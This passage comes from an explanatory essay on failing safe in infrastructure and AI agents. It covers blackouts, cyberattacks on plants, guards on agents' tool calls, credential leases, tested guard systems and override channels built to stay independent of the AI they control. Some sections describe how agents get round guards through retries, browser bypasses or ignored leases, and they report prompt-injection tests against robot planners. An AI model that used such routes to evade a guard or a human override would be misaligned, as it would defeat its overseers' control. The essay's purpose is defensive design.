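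If a device checks its key in software, an attacker who gets in once can also disable that check. It's safer if the key physically disconnects the circuit that writes new programs. An alarm in the control room should sound whenever the key is in the wrong position. The works could also add a mechanical limit that software can't change, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

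CISA suggests that a plant consider shutting down when it detects a compromise on its safety network, since this may limit the damage to financial loss. The plant may keep running if the compromised machine is a disconnected workstation. This advice is sensible for a refinery, which can stop, but a waterworks with a compromised safety system would do better to switch to its fallback controller and have someone monitor the chemical dose manually.

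The TRITON attack shows that safety systems must actually be separate from control systems, but it isn't evidence in favor of a central AI. Attackers who can reprogram a safety controller could also attack the central AI, and through it reach every site that accepts its commands.

### The 2003 blackout

A local device can also do damage while working as its engineers intended. On August 14, 2003, relays in Ohio disconnected several power lines that had touched overgrown trees. The power moved to other lines and overloaded them. Relays disconnected those lines too, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Thousands of separate events took place on the grid between 4:10 and 4:13 p.m.

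Many of the relays that spread the blackout worked by dividing the voltage by the current. A short circuit on a line makes the voltage drop and the current soar, so the ratio becomes small. The widest setting on these relays, called zone 3, is a backup that covers faults on lines further away, so it trips at a larger ratio than the other settings.

An overload can look like a distant fault. Suppose, for simplicity, that the normal voltage-to-current ratio is 1 and zone 3 trips at 0.5. A line with 1.8 times its normal current and 90% of its normal voltage has a ratio of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the relay disconnects it although nothing is broken. The load then moves to the next line, where the same thing may happen.

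These relays made the blackout spread much further and faster, though they didn't start it. Without them, some of the overloaded lines might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before they sagged into something. Even 15 minutes might have been long enough for operators to disconnect some customers in Ohio and save the rest. However, the alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room had failed silently about two hours earlier, and the operators there had been slow to realize it.

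Islanding didn't prevent a blackout in Cleveland either. The area was cut off from the rest of the grid with too little generation. Relays shed about 1,750 megawatts (MW) of load, but the frequency kept falling and the power plants disconnected.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, involved a different quantity, voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which blamed a combination of many factors.

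Grid operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why this made the grid unstable. When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power. The lines also carried less power, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

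The timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows how quickly this happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

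The panel found that many plants had protection settings that didn't match the requirements, so some disconnected when they shouldn't have. According to Power Magazine, some tripped at too low a voltage, and others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. These settings were too tight, and a tighter limit isn't always safer. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid and some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

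The load-shedding relays then made the cascade worse. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that they started disconnecting customers as the frequency fell towards 48 Hz. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the relays on its own network had worked correctly. But Bialek pointed out that the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants dropped out. The relays were well suited to a shortage of power, but engineers hadn't designed them for a cascade that began with high voltage.

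Central control didn't do well either. Half an hour earlier, operators had calmed two episodes of unstable power flow by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, but this also raised the voltage. Spain's shunt reactors could lower it, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and ENTSO-E found that there was no time to connect the rest.

Most of the panel's technical remedies involve better local devices. It wants reactors that switch on automatically and power plants that respond to the voltage they measure. According to Bialek, Portugal already required its renewable plants to respond to voltage this way and had no voltage problem of its own, although Spain's collapse brought down the Portuguese grid too. The panel also wants grid operators to check the plants' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even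 those that cause no immediate trouble.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during cold, snowy weather. The farms lost contact with the local grid operators but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team.

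| Equipment | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control units | Installed corrupted software or deleted files | Grid companies couldn't monitor or control the farms |
| Devices linking older equipment to the network | Reset them and changed their passwords and addresses | Repairs took longer |
| Protective relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files | The relays shut down and wouldn't restart |
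| Turbines and solar panels | No reported damage | They kept generating |

The damaged units relayed measurements and commands, and the turbines could keep turning without them, which supports the case for local control. In the terms used for the waterworks, generation failed open when the remote link was lost.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation, so the farms may have kept running partly because of what the attackers chose to break. If the sites with the two dead relays kept generating without backup protection, a short circuit could have caused serious damage. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid that day, so the attack didn't test whether the wider system could cope.

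The farms were also much less independent than they appeared. They all had the same make of firewall, which accepted logins from the internet with only a password, and much of the other equipment still had its factory passwords. The main type of remote control unit could check the signature on new software, but nobody had turned this check on at any of the sites. Even if they had, a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it.

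CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers also got from a wind farm into a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network that the grid company used for remote control. The attackers got into the wind farm's mobile router, searched the network for other devices and found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password.

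The attackers then stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment for the process. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from saved copies while the attackers were still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The private network was meant to connect a center to its sites, but it also connected the sites to each other. CERT Polska recommends blocking traffic between sites and trusting such a network no more than the internet if the plant can't check its security. A company with forty waterworks should do the same, because otherwise an intruder who breaks into the smallest works can reach all the others. It should also keep a tested copy of each controller's program on site.

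### What still needs a center

Local devices work well together when each can measure what it needs to act correctly. Load-shedding relays can, because the whole grid shares one frequency. In 2003, a relay couldn't distinguish an overload from a distant fault, and in 2025 a solar plant had no measurement showing that disconnecting would push its neighbours over the voltage limit. In both cases, someone with a view of the whole grid needed to work out in advance how the devices would affect each other.

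That work belongs at the center, but it doesn't have to happen during the emergency. A rough division looks like this:

| Time available | Example | What should act |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Short circuit on a power line | Protective relay |
| Seconds | Sudden shortage of power | Load-shedding relays with preset thresholds |
| Minutes to a few hours | Rising voltage, or an overdose of chlorine | Automatic equipment at the site, with operators watching |
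| Many hours or longer | Choosing settings, or sharing water between towns | The center, with or without AI |

Some decisions need live information from elsewhere, but it doesn't always have to come through a central controller. Relays at the two ends of a power line can compare their currents over a direct link. If the currents match, the line is at worst overloaded, so neither relay needs to disconnect it immediately. If the link fails, each relay can go back to using only its own measurements.

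Restarting a grid does require central coordination. Engineers in Spain began their restart by building small islands of power around individual plants, but several collapsed, according to Power Magazine. Crews had to re-energize those regions from neighbouring ones, in an order that no single plant's operators could have worked out.

A central AI could be very useful for choosing settings. It could simulate thousands of failures and look for combinations in which local devices worsen each other's faults, which is difficult to do by hand. At the forty waterworks, it might find that after a regional power cut every pump would restart in the same minute and overload the supply again. It could then propose a different restart delay for each works, which an engineer would check and install at the pumps.

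## What a software agent should do when its permission check fails

A dosing pump can have a mechanical limit that no software can change. An AI agent that handles files, accounts and purchases usually has no such limit, because it acts only through software. Such an agent is a language model with *tools*, which are programs that let it act, for example by sending an email or placing an order. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. A guard outside the model can check every call before it takes effect. The guard may crash or lose its connection, so its designers have to decide what happens to the calls when it fails.

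### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the waterworks has an agent that keeps the chlorine store full. The works uses about 12 kilograms a day, and the agent wants to order 300 kilograms, enough for 25 days. The order goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The agent fills in a form with fixed fields: the supplier, the product, the amount and a unique order number.
2. **Policy check.** The guard compares the form with the works' rules, such as a list of approved suppliers and a limit of 400 kilograms a month.
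3. **Credential.** If the order passes, the guard obtains a digital pass that is valid for this one order. It gives the pass to the ordering program, so the agent never holds it.
4. **Execution.** The ordering program sends the order to the supplier.
5. **Log.** The guard records the order before it goes out and adds the result afterwards.

Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | What goes wrong | What should happen |
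|---|---|---|
| Request | A field is missing | Reject the order and tell the agent which field |
| Policy check | The guard crashes or times out | Block the order, try the guard a few more times, then alert a person |
| Policy check | The guard can't fetch the latest rules | Use the last valid copy for up to a day, then block |
| Credential | The server that issues passes is down | Block the order |
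| Execution | The supplier doesn't reply | Find out whether the order went through before doing anything else |
| Log | The guard can't write the first entry | Block the order |
| Log | The guard can't write the result | Keep a local copy and block further orders |

The chlorine order fails closed at every step before execution because the works still has three weeks' supply. A day's delay does almost no harm, while a wrong order wastes money and could leave more chlorine on site than the works can store safely. An agent that calls out repair crews to burst mains would need different answers.

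An order with a blank field is easy to reject, but a blank in the rules is more dangerous because a program may read an empty limit as no limit. A saved copy of the rules is usually fine to use for a while, but it needs an expiry time in case the factory has just removed a supplier for fraud.

A timeout during execution is the hardest case because the supplier may have received the order even though the agent got no reply. If the agent retries with a new order number, the supplier may fill the order twice and deliver 600 kilograms to the works. Reusing the old number lets the supplier recognize the duplicate and ignore it.

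A log helps people find out what happened, but it doesn't prevent anything. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which AI agents could steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings. Signing and recording every action left crime unchanged. Rules that refused harmful actions before they took effect reduced it to zero, blocking 341 attempts in 18 runs. The drop to zero follows almost automatically from the design, but the lack of change under logging should concern anyone who relies mainly on an audit log.

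### How retries and bypasses undo a block

A guard designed to fail closed can still fail open because of the code around it. A common mistake is to write a program that sends an order unless the guard returns a refusal. If the guard crashes, it returns no refusal, and the program sends the order. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's default, the program would send the order only after receiving an approval that matches it exactly.

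Retries cause a similar problem if the program treats "no" and "no answer" alike. Asking again makes sense when the guard hasn't answered. When it has refused, asking again gives a bad order another chance, especially if the guard is itself a language model whose answers vary. Suppose it wrongly approves a certain bad order 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that submits the order 20 times gets it through with probability

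1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A refusal should therefore stand until the agent changes something relevant in the order, and the number of changed versions needs a limit too.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that work roughly this way. When a guard rejects a call, it returns the reason, such as a missing customer number, and the agent can revise the call and try again. After a set number of attempts, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. The guards corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The failures were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a necessary step.

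A *bypass* is another route to the same action. If the agent also has a web browser logged in to the supplier's site, it may place the order there when the ordering tool stops responding. It can do this without hostile intent, just by trying to finish its task. People create bypasses too, for example by adding a "skip the check" setting during an outage and forgetting to remove it.

The best protection is for the supplier's account to accept only orders that carry the guard's pass. Staff can test this by switching the guard off and trying to place a small order by every route the agent has. If any order arrives, the guard fails open.

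### Credentials that expire unless renewed

The works may also need to revoke the agent's permission. It could send a message cancelling the agent's credential, but that message may not arrive if the network is down or an attacker is blocking it. Engineers can instead use a *lease*, a credential that expires unless someone renews it. If the agent loses contact, it loses its authority when the lease expires, without any message being sent.

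Suppose the agent has a ten-minute lease for routine tool calls, and the guard renews it every five minutes. When contact is lost, the lease has between five and ten minutes left. At 20 calls a minute, the agent could make up to 200 more calls. A one-minute lease, renewed every 30 seconds, would reduce that to 20. But an outage of just over 30 seconds at the renewal server might then stop the agent.

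A lease works only if the tools enforce it, because an altered agent could ignore its own lease. The tools have to check the expiry time against a clock that the agent can't change. Renewal also has to depend on a real check. If a program renews the lease whenever the agent is running, an altered agent keeps its authority indefinitely.

If many agents use one renewal server, its failure stops them all within minutes, much like the mass halts of robotaxis. A company can reduce this risk by running several independent servers, or by granting longer leases for actions that can do little damage.

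### AuthGuard-R and its emergency actions

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a guard for robots that take their plans from a language model. A human operator or other trusted system signs a "mission" that lists the robot, its permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. The language model proposes each action. One gate checks that the action belongs to the mission, another checks that it is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both checks pass.

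The two gates catch different problems. Suppose a hospital robot is sent to take medicine to Station 101, and through its camera it reads a sign saying that all deliveries now go to Station 103. Driving to Station 103 is safe, but nobody authorized it.

For ordinary actions, the mission gate fails closed on any error, including an invalid signature, a missing field, outdated information about the robot or a crash in the policy checker. A robot that can do nothing may still be dangerous, for instance if its arm is pressing on something, so the design lets a separate policy authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the robot's controller must not carry out the model's raw commands if the gate crashes.

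The first test of the gates used 11 unauthorized but physically safe actions and 7 legitimate ones. The safety gate alone approved all 18. The two gates together blocked the 11 unauthorized actions and allowed the 7 legitimate ones.

They then tried to mislead two language models with false instructions, such as text on a sign or in an audio transcript. Some attacks used fixed wording that became more forceful over up to three rounds. In the rest, another model used each response to rewrite the attack.

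| Model | Attack | Trials | Unauthorized actions proposed | Blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed wording | 60 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed wording | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 60 | 36 | 36 |

The gate blocked all 109 unauthorized actions, although one model proposed far more of them than the other. This is good evidence that the gate doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the gate fails, because no test crashed the gate or used the emergency actions. They also didn't involve a physical or simulated robot.

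In an early mistake, the gate let a robot return to base when it shouldn't have, because the mission didn't require the battery to be low. Returning to a safe position is also one of the suggested emergency actions, so if its conditions are too loose, an attacker could keep interrupting deliveries by faking emergencies.

Restarting the gate can also make it fail open. The gate keeps a register of completed missions so that nobody can reuse them. If staff restore the register from a backup after a crash, missions completed since the backup may become valid again. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest preventing this by using a counter that can only go up or keeping a trusted copy of the register elsewhere.

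### Parallax and its separate processes

A signed mission suits a delivery robot because someone can list in advance what the robot needs to do. Such a list is much harder to write for a general assistant on a personal computer. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tries to stop such an assistant from doing harm without listing every permitted action.

Parallax splits the agent into two processes. One runs the language model and has no direct access to files or tools. The other can carry out actions but does no planning. Every action the model proposes must pass up to four stages of checks: fixed rules, a pattern matcher and a small trained classifier, a separate language model, and finally a person. An error at any stage blocks the action. If the person doesn't answer within five minutes, that counts as a refusal.

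The separation can fail if someone sets it up incorrectly, so at startup the model's process tries several actions that should be impossible, such as writing a file outside its own area. If any of them succeeds, the system does not start.

Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the language model, so he bypassed the model and submitted 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks, along with 50 legitimate ones. The default settings blocked 277 of the harmful calls and none of the legitimate ones. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful calls, but also 18 legitimate ones. Fokou had added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the system may do worse against new attacks. He also points out that users tend to disable a guard that often blocks legitimate work, and then nothing checks the agent.

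Parallax doesn't fail closed everywhere. Users download the classifier separately, and if it's missing, the system starts anyway with only the pattern matcher and logs one warning. The separate language model resolved 73 of the attack cases in the tests, but by default it can run only 100 checks a day. After that, the system falls back on the earlier stages. An attacker could use up the day's checks and then try again, unless the system blocks the actions the model would have reviewed.

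### Google Cloud's crashing policy service

Two large outages show how failing closed can disrupt service when everyone's traffic must pass a check. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the first outage, which began on June 12, 2025. Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, or usage limit.

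Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota feature that couldn't handle blank fields. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone entered a policy change with blank fields. The change reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Requests returned errors because nothing could approve them.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty feature within 40. But in the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which copies Google's first statement, gives a total of three hours. Some effects lasted until after 6 p.m., according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

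Programs can avoid this kind of rush by waiting a random time before each retry and raising the maximum wait after each failure, for example to 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Agents need the same rule, or thousands of them could overload a guard just as it restarts.

Google announced that it would divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still go through when a check fails. This is sensible for quotas, since usually the worst result is that some customers use more than their share. It would be dangerous for authorization, because a stranger might be able to read a customer's data. Google didn't specify whether the change would cover both. The waterworks should keep quota and authorization checks separate in its own guard. If the part that counts orders fails, the guard could perhaps let a small order through, but it should never let through an order from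 an unidentified sender.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

The second outage, at Cloudflare on November 18, 2025, began with the failed update to its bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions, which filled the detector's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file lists the traits the model uses, normally about 60, and the duplicates took it over the software's limit of 200.

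Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, the program that handles their web traffic, to a new one. The same file affected the two differently:

| Proxy | What it did | What customers experienced |
|---|---|---|
| New | Crashed and returned errors | Visitors couldn't reach their sites |
| Old | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors; sites that ignored the score noticed nothing |

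The new proxy failed closed. The old one kept running but replaced the missing score with zero, which customers' rules treated as a real result, so every visitor looked like a bot. If zero had meant "no risk", the same mistake would have let everything through. A check that can't produce an answer should return "unknown", and every rule that uses the answer should state what to do in that case.

Errors began at 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes. The cause was hard to find because the system produced a new file every five minutes and some of the files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's access controls also kept some staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem.

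Other Cloudflare services failed in different ways that day. Its login service, Access, blocked most new logins, but people already logged in could continue. Its email filter lost a source of information about senders but kept running with less accurate spam detection.

After a second outage in December, Cloudflare promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in the critical software that handles traffic. The bot detector, for example, now fails open if it has no earlier configuration to fall back on.

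Guards on AI agents shouldn't automatically follow this example. Unlike a visit to a website, the works' chlorine order can wait until tomorrow, and a wrong order is hard to undo.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

Blocking a call is safest before a task has started. Blocking one halfway through can leave things worse than if the task had been finished or never begun. Suppose another agent at the works flushes a dirty main by opening a drain valve for 20 minutes, but the agent's lease runs out after 10 minutes and it can no longer close the valve. If the drain takes 300 cubic metres an hour and the pumps only match the town's demand, a full hilltop tank will be empty in 10 hours.

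The trading firm Knight Capital had a far more expensive version of this problem on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* how Knight's automated router, which was not an AI, made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a known coding defect left the router unable to recognize when it had filled an order. It therefore kept sending more orders, much as the works' agent might keep ordering chlorine if the supplier's replies never arrived.

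Stopping the router ended the unwanted trades but didn't undo them. Knight was left with several billion dollars in positions it didn't want, and it eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC. If the positions were worth $5 billion, every 1% move against the firm would cost it another $50 million. A guard that blocked all trading at that point would have stopped Knight from selling, so the losses could have kept growing.

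Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A separate guard could also have compared the shares traded with the shares customers had ordered and blocked new orders as soon as the totals stopped matching, while still allowing trades that reduced the unwanted positions.

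### Leaving a task in a safe condition

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of which steps are complete and which remain. For the flushing task, it might read "drain valve opened at 14:05, must close by 14:25". The agent should save it where staff can read it even if the agent stops working. Whoever takes over should look at the valve itself, because the agent may have failed between moving it and updating the record.

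Reversible steps also make a halt less harmful. Parallax copies a file before overwriting or deleting it, so a user can restore the old version. By default, it keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. Copies can't undo effects outside the computer, such as an email someone has already read, so an agent should leave any irreversible step until last. For the chlorine order, it can compare prices, fill in the form and get every approval before it sends the order.

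Some tasks are dangerous to stop partway through, however carefully the agent orders the steps. Before the agent opens the drain valve, the guard should check that the lease will last until the valve is closed again. A better solution is a timer at the valve that closes it after 25 minutes, whatever happens to the agent. The guard can also authorize the closing command in advance, as AuthGuard-R does for a robot's stop command.

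Once the agent has finished or undone the current step, it can switch to a *read-only mode*, where it can view information but not change it. The works' agent could keep monitoring the chlorine store and draft an order for a person to place. The agent's credentials should enforce the restriction, because an instruction in the prompt has no effect if the model doesn't follow it.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm. If it can see customer records and search the web, it could leak the records in its search terms, so a read-only credential should cover only what the agent needs and give it no way to send data outside. Read-only mode is suitable when the guard has crashed and there is no reason to distrust the agent. If staff suspect that someone has altered the agent, they should stop it completely, because its draft orders could mislead the person who approves them.

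## Building an override channel that does not share the system's failures

Staff who want to stop a suspect AI completely need a command that still works when the AI, its guard and its network don't. The waterworks already has a manual override, a human command that takes precedence over the automatic controller. The operator presses a "manual" button on the screen, which sends a message across the plant's network to the AI controller, and the AI stops giving orders. This is convenient on an ordinary day, but the message never arrives if the network is down, and an attacker who has altered the AI can make it ignore the message.

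A dependable override needs its own path to the machinery. Companies sometimes believe they have one, then find out in an emergency that it ran through the system that failed.

### Acting on the pump instead of the AI

A stop message to the AI is just another input to a program, so it does nothing if the program has frozen. If an attacker has rewritten the program, the screen may show "manual" while the program keeps sending commands. The override should therefore act directly on the actuator, such as the dosing pump, or on its power supply.

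The works could fit a selector switch beside the dosing pump. The normal position connects the pump to the AI's guard, and the other position disconnects the guard and connects the fallback controller. The AI can then keep ordering 5 milligrams per litre, but its orders no longer reach the pump.

The large water pumps need a different arrangement. Each has a small built-in computer that sets the motor's speed. An override that sends this computer a stop command relies on its firmware (its stored software), which an attacker may have replaced. A *contactor*, a heavy-duty switch in the pump's supply cable, can stop the motor whatever the firmware does. Because a sudden power cut may burst a main, a timer could allow the computer a minute to slow the motor, then open the contactor whether or not the motor has slowed.

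The designer also has to decide what happens if the override's wire breaks. In a "de-energize to trip" circuit, a current holds the override off, so a broken wire triggers it. In an "energize to trip" circuit, the override needs a current to act, so a broken wire disables it without anyone noticing. De-energize to trip suits the selector switch, because an accidental switch to the fallback controller only wastes some chlorine. Energize to trip may suit the contactors, because accidentally stopping the water pumps leaves the town with six hours of water. A small test current through the contactors' wire can then be monitored, with an alarm if the wire breaks.

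### Checking independence

The works can check whether an override is independent in four steps:

1. List everything the override needs, from the person who decides to use it to the switch that moves.
2. For each item, list what that item needs in turn.
3. Cross out everything that the AI system also needs or can alter.
4. See whether the override would still work with what is left. If not, replace the crossed-out items and repeat the check.

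Suppose the works plans a stop button on a web page, so that staff can cut the dosing pump's power from home. Every item on the list fails the check:

| The override needs | In the first plan | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The AI computer's supply | One blown fuse disables both | Its own battery |
| Network | The plant's network | An intruder there can block the command | A separate cable or mobile link |
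| Name lookup | A company server that turns names into network addresses | The page won't open if the server is down | A fixed address stored in the device |
| Login | The company's login server | Nobody can log in if the server is down | A code that the device checks itself |
| Firmware | Remote updates from the AI's supplier | The supplier, or an intruder there, can alter both | A plain relay with no software |
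| Displays | A screen that shows the AI's data | It may show a running pump as stopped | A flow gauge on the chlorine line |
| Building access | Electronic badges | The badge readers use the plant's network | A metal key in a sealed box |
| Staff phones | Calls over the company's network | Nobody can reach the person with the key | A second carrier, or radios |

Step 3 includes the words "or can alter" because an AI with permission to change the plant's firewall rules can block the override, even if it doesn't need the firewall to run the pumps.

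Step 2 often reveals less obvious shared dependencies. A second phone company's mast may take its power from the same substation as the works, and NIST warns that two providers may use the same cable. The battery's charger may share a fuse with the AI.

The works can't remove every shared part. The AI and the override act on the same dosing pump, and if a fault in the pump lets chlorine run through it, neither can stop the flow. A hand-operated valve on the chlorine line lets staff shut it off.

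### Facebook's outage in October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook simultaneously lost its main network and its out-of-band access, the separate channel for reaching its equipment. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links its data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but it had a bug.

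The name lookup servers were still running, but Facebook had designed them to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centers, since this usually meant their own connection was unhealthy. When the backbone went down, they all withdrew at once. This broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to find the fault. Facebook did not explain why its out-of-band access was down too.

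Employees also lost company email and internal messaging, and their badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). Engineers had to go to the data centers in person, but Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM reported that the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening.

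A single command could remove or obstruct four of the eight items in the works' table: the network, name lookup, building access and staff communications. A review of any one of them alone might still have found a sensible arrangement.

### Rogers' outage in July 2022

Nine months later, the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers had a similar failure. Xona Partners reviewed it for the country's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. Its *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that at 4:43 a.m. on July 8, 2022, staff deleted a filter that limited the routing data reaching the core of the network. The core routers crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly a day.

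Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment remotely, but it ran over the core network that had crashed. Its operations centre had no backup link through another company, and most of its staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. Staff took more than two hours to reach the operations centre. Almost five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from rival carriers to its sites so that people could communicate.

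Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They couldn't initially read the error logs on the failed routers, had made several changes that night, and at first misdiagnosed the fault. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency network. It argued that its operations centre had no connection until then, but Xona Partners replied that the warning didn't have to come from the operations centre.

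Many customers couldn't call 9-1-1 because Rogers' radio masts stayed on when the network behind them failed. Phones remained connected to the masts and did not automatically switch to another carrier. A backup that starts only when the main path disappears may never start if part of that path still responds. At the works, an operator should be able to use the override at any time, without waiting for software to detect that the plant's network has failed.

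Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, added links from other companies and given its incident team backup phones. According to the CRTC's *General Information*, a page of correspondence about the outage, Rogers confirmed in July 2025 that it had carried out all the measures Xona Partners recommended.

A router can also guard against mistakes without a second channel, by restoring its previous settings unless the engineer confirms a change within a set time. An engineer who has accidentally cut off their own access can't confirm, so the router undoes the change. Rogers had not set this up on the routers involved, though Xona Partners was unsure whether it would have helped. The works could use it whenever someone changes the network settings that the override relies on.

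### Buttons, valves and radio links

The main kinds of override channel differ in how far they reach, how fast they act and who could interfere with them:

| Channel | Reach | Speed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated valve | The valve itself | Minutes, plus travel | Only people on site, but it can seize up |
| Hardwired stop button | One site | Under a second, plus travel | People on site, including those who press it by accident |
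| Separate management network | Every site with a connection | Seconds | Anyone who gets into that network |
| Mobile link | Anywhere with coverage | Seconds to a minute | Remote intruders, jamming, and masts that lose power |
| Satellite link | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Seconds | Remote intruders, jamming, and failures at the satellite company |

An operator must be on site to use the two channels that are hardest to attack remotely. If the works is unstaffed at night and the operator lives an hour away, the drive takes up an hour of the 1.7 hours before an overdose becomes harmful. A company with forty works may have sites that nobody can reach in time.

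Remote links solve this, but they also give intruders a way in. In Poland, attackers used a private mobile network to get from a wind farm into a heat and power plant. A remote override should therefore carry as few commands as possible. If the works' mobile link can only switch the dosing to the fallback controller, someone who breaks into it can waste some chlorine but can't poison the water. A general-purpose login over the same link would be much more dangerous.

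A reasonable combination is a selector switch and a hand valve on site, plus one limited remote link. Xona Partners advised Rogers to add satellite connections at its most important locations, because they don't depend on nearby cables or masts. A satellite terminal still needs power, so it should have its own battery.

### How much a shared cause costs

A second path is valuable because both paths seldom fail at once. Suppose that each path is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out at once

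0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each path's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this fraction beta, β, and use it to split the failures into a shared part and an independent part. If q is the fraction of time each path is out, the chance that both are out is about

βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%.

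That is eleven times worse than the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures.

| Share of failures in common | Both paths out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.21% |

A tenth is realistic for similar equipment, and perhaps optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of β between 11% for pressure safety valves and 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations may have overstated the reliability of backup equipment.

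These values describe components of the same kind, such as several shutdown valves on one platform. A hand valve and a satellite link should have much less in common. But the installations varied widely, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment while others had far more than expected. The works can't just copy a figure from a table, but it can look for the three kinds of cause that Hauge and colleagues recorded, which are design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Two switches share a design cause if they come from the same faulty batch, an environmental cause if they sit in the same damp cabinet, and an operation and maintenance cause if a technician wires both incorrectly.

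Adding paths doesn't help much if they share a cause of failure. If the same cause also disables a third path, all three are out about 0.10% of the time, compared with 0.11% for two. Halving the shared fraction to 5% lowers the figure for two paths to 0.06%. Moving one switch to a dry cabinet may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third switch.

The calculation covers only accidental failures. An attacker who wants to disable both paths will look for whatever they share, so both can be vulnerable to the same attack even when β is small.

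### Remote access to Oslo's buses

An override that lets the owner take control from an AI could also let an outsider take control from the owner. A supplier's maintenance link creates the same danger, even if nobody thinks of it as an override.

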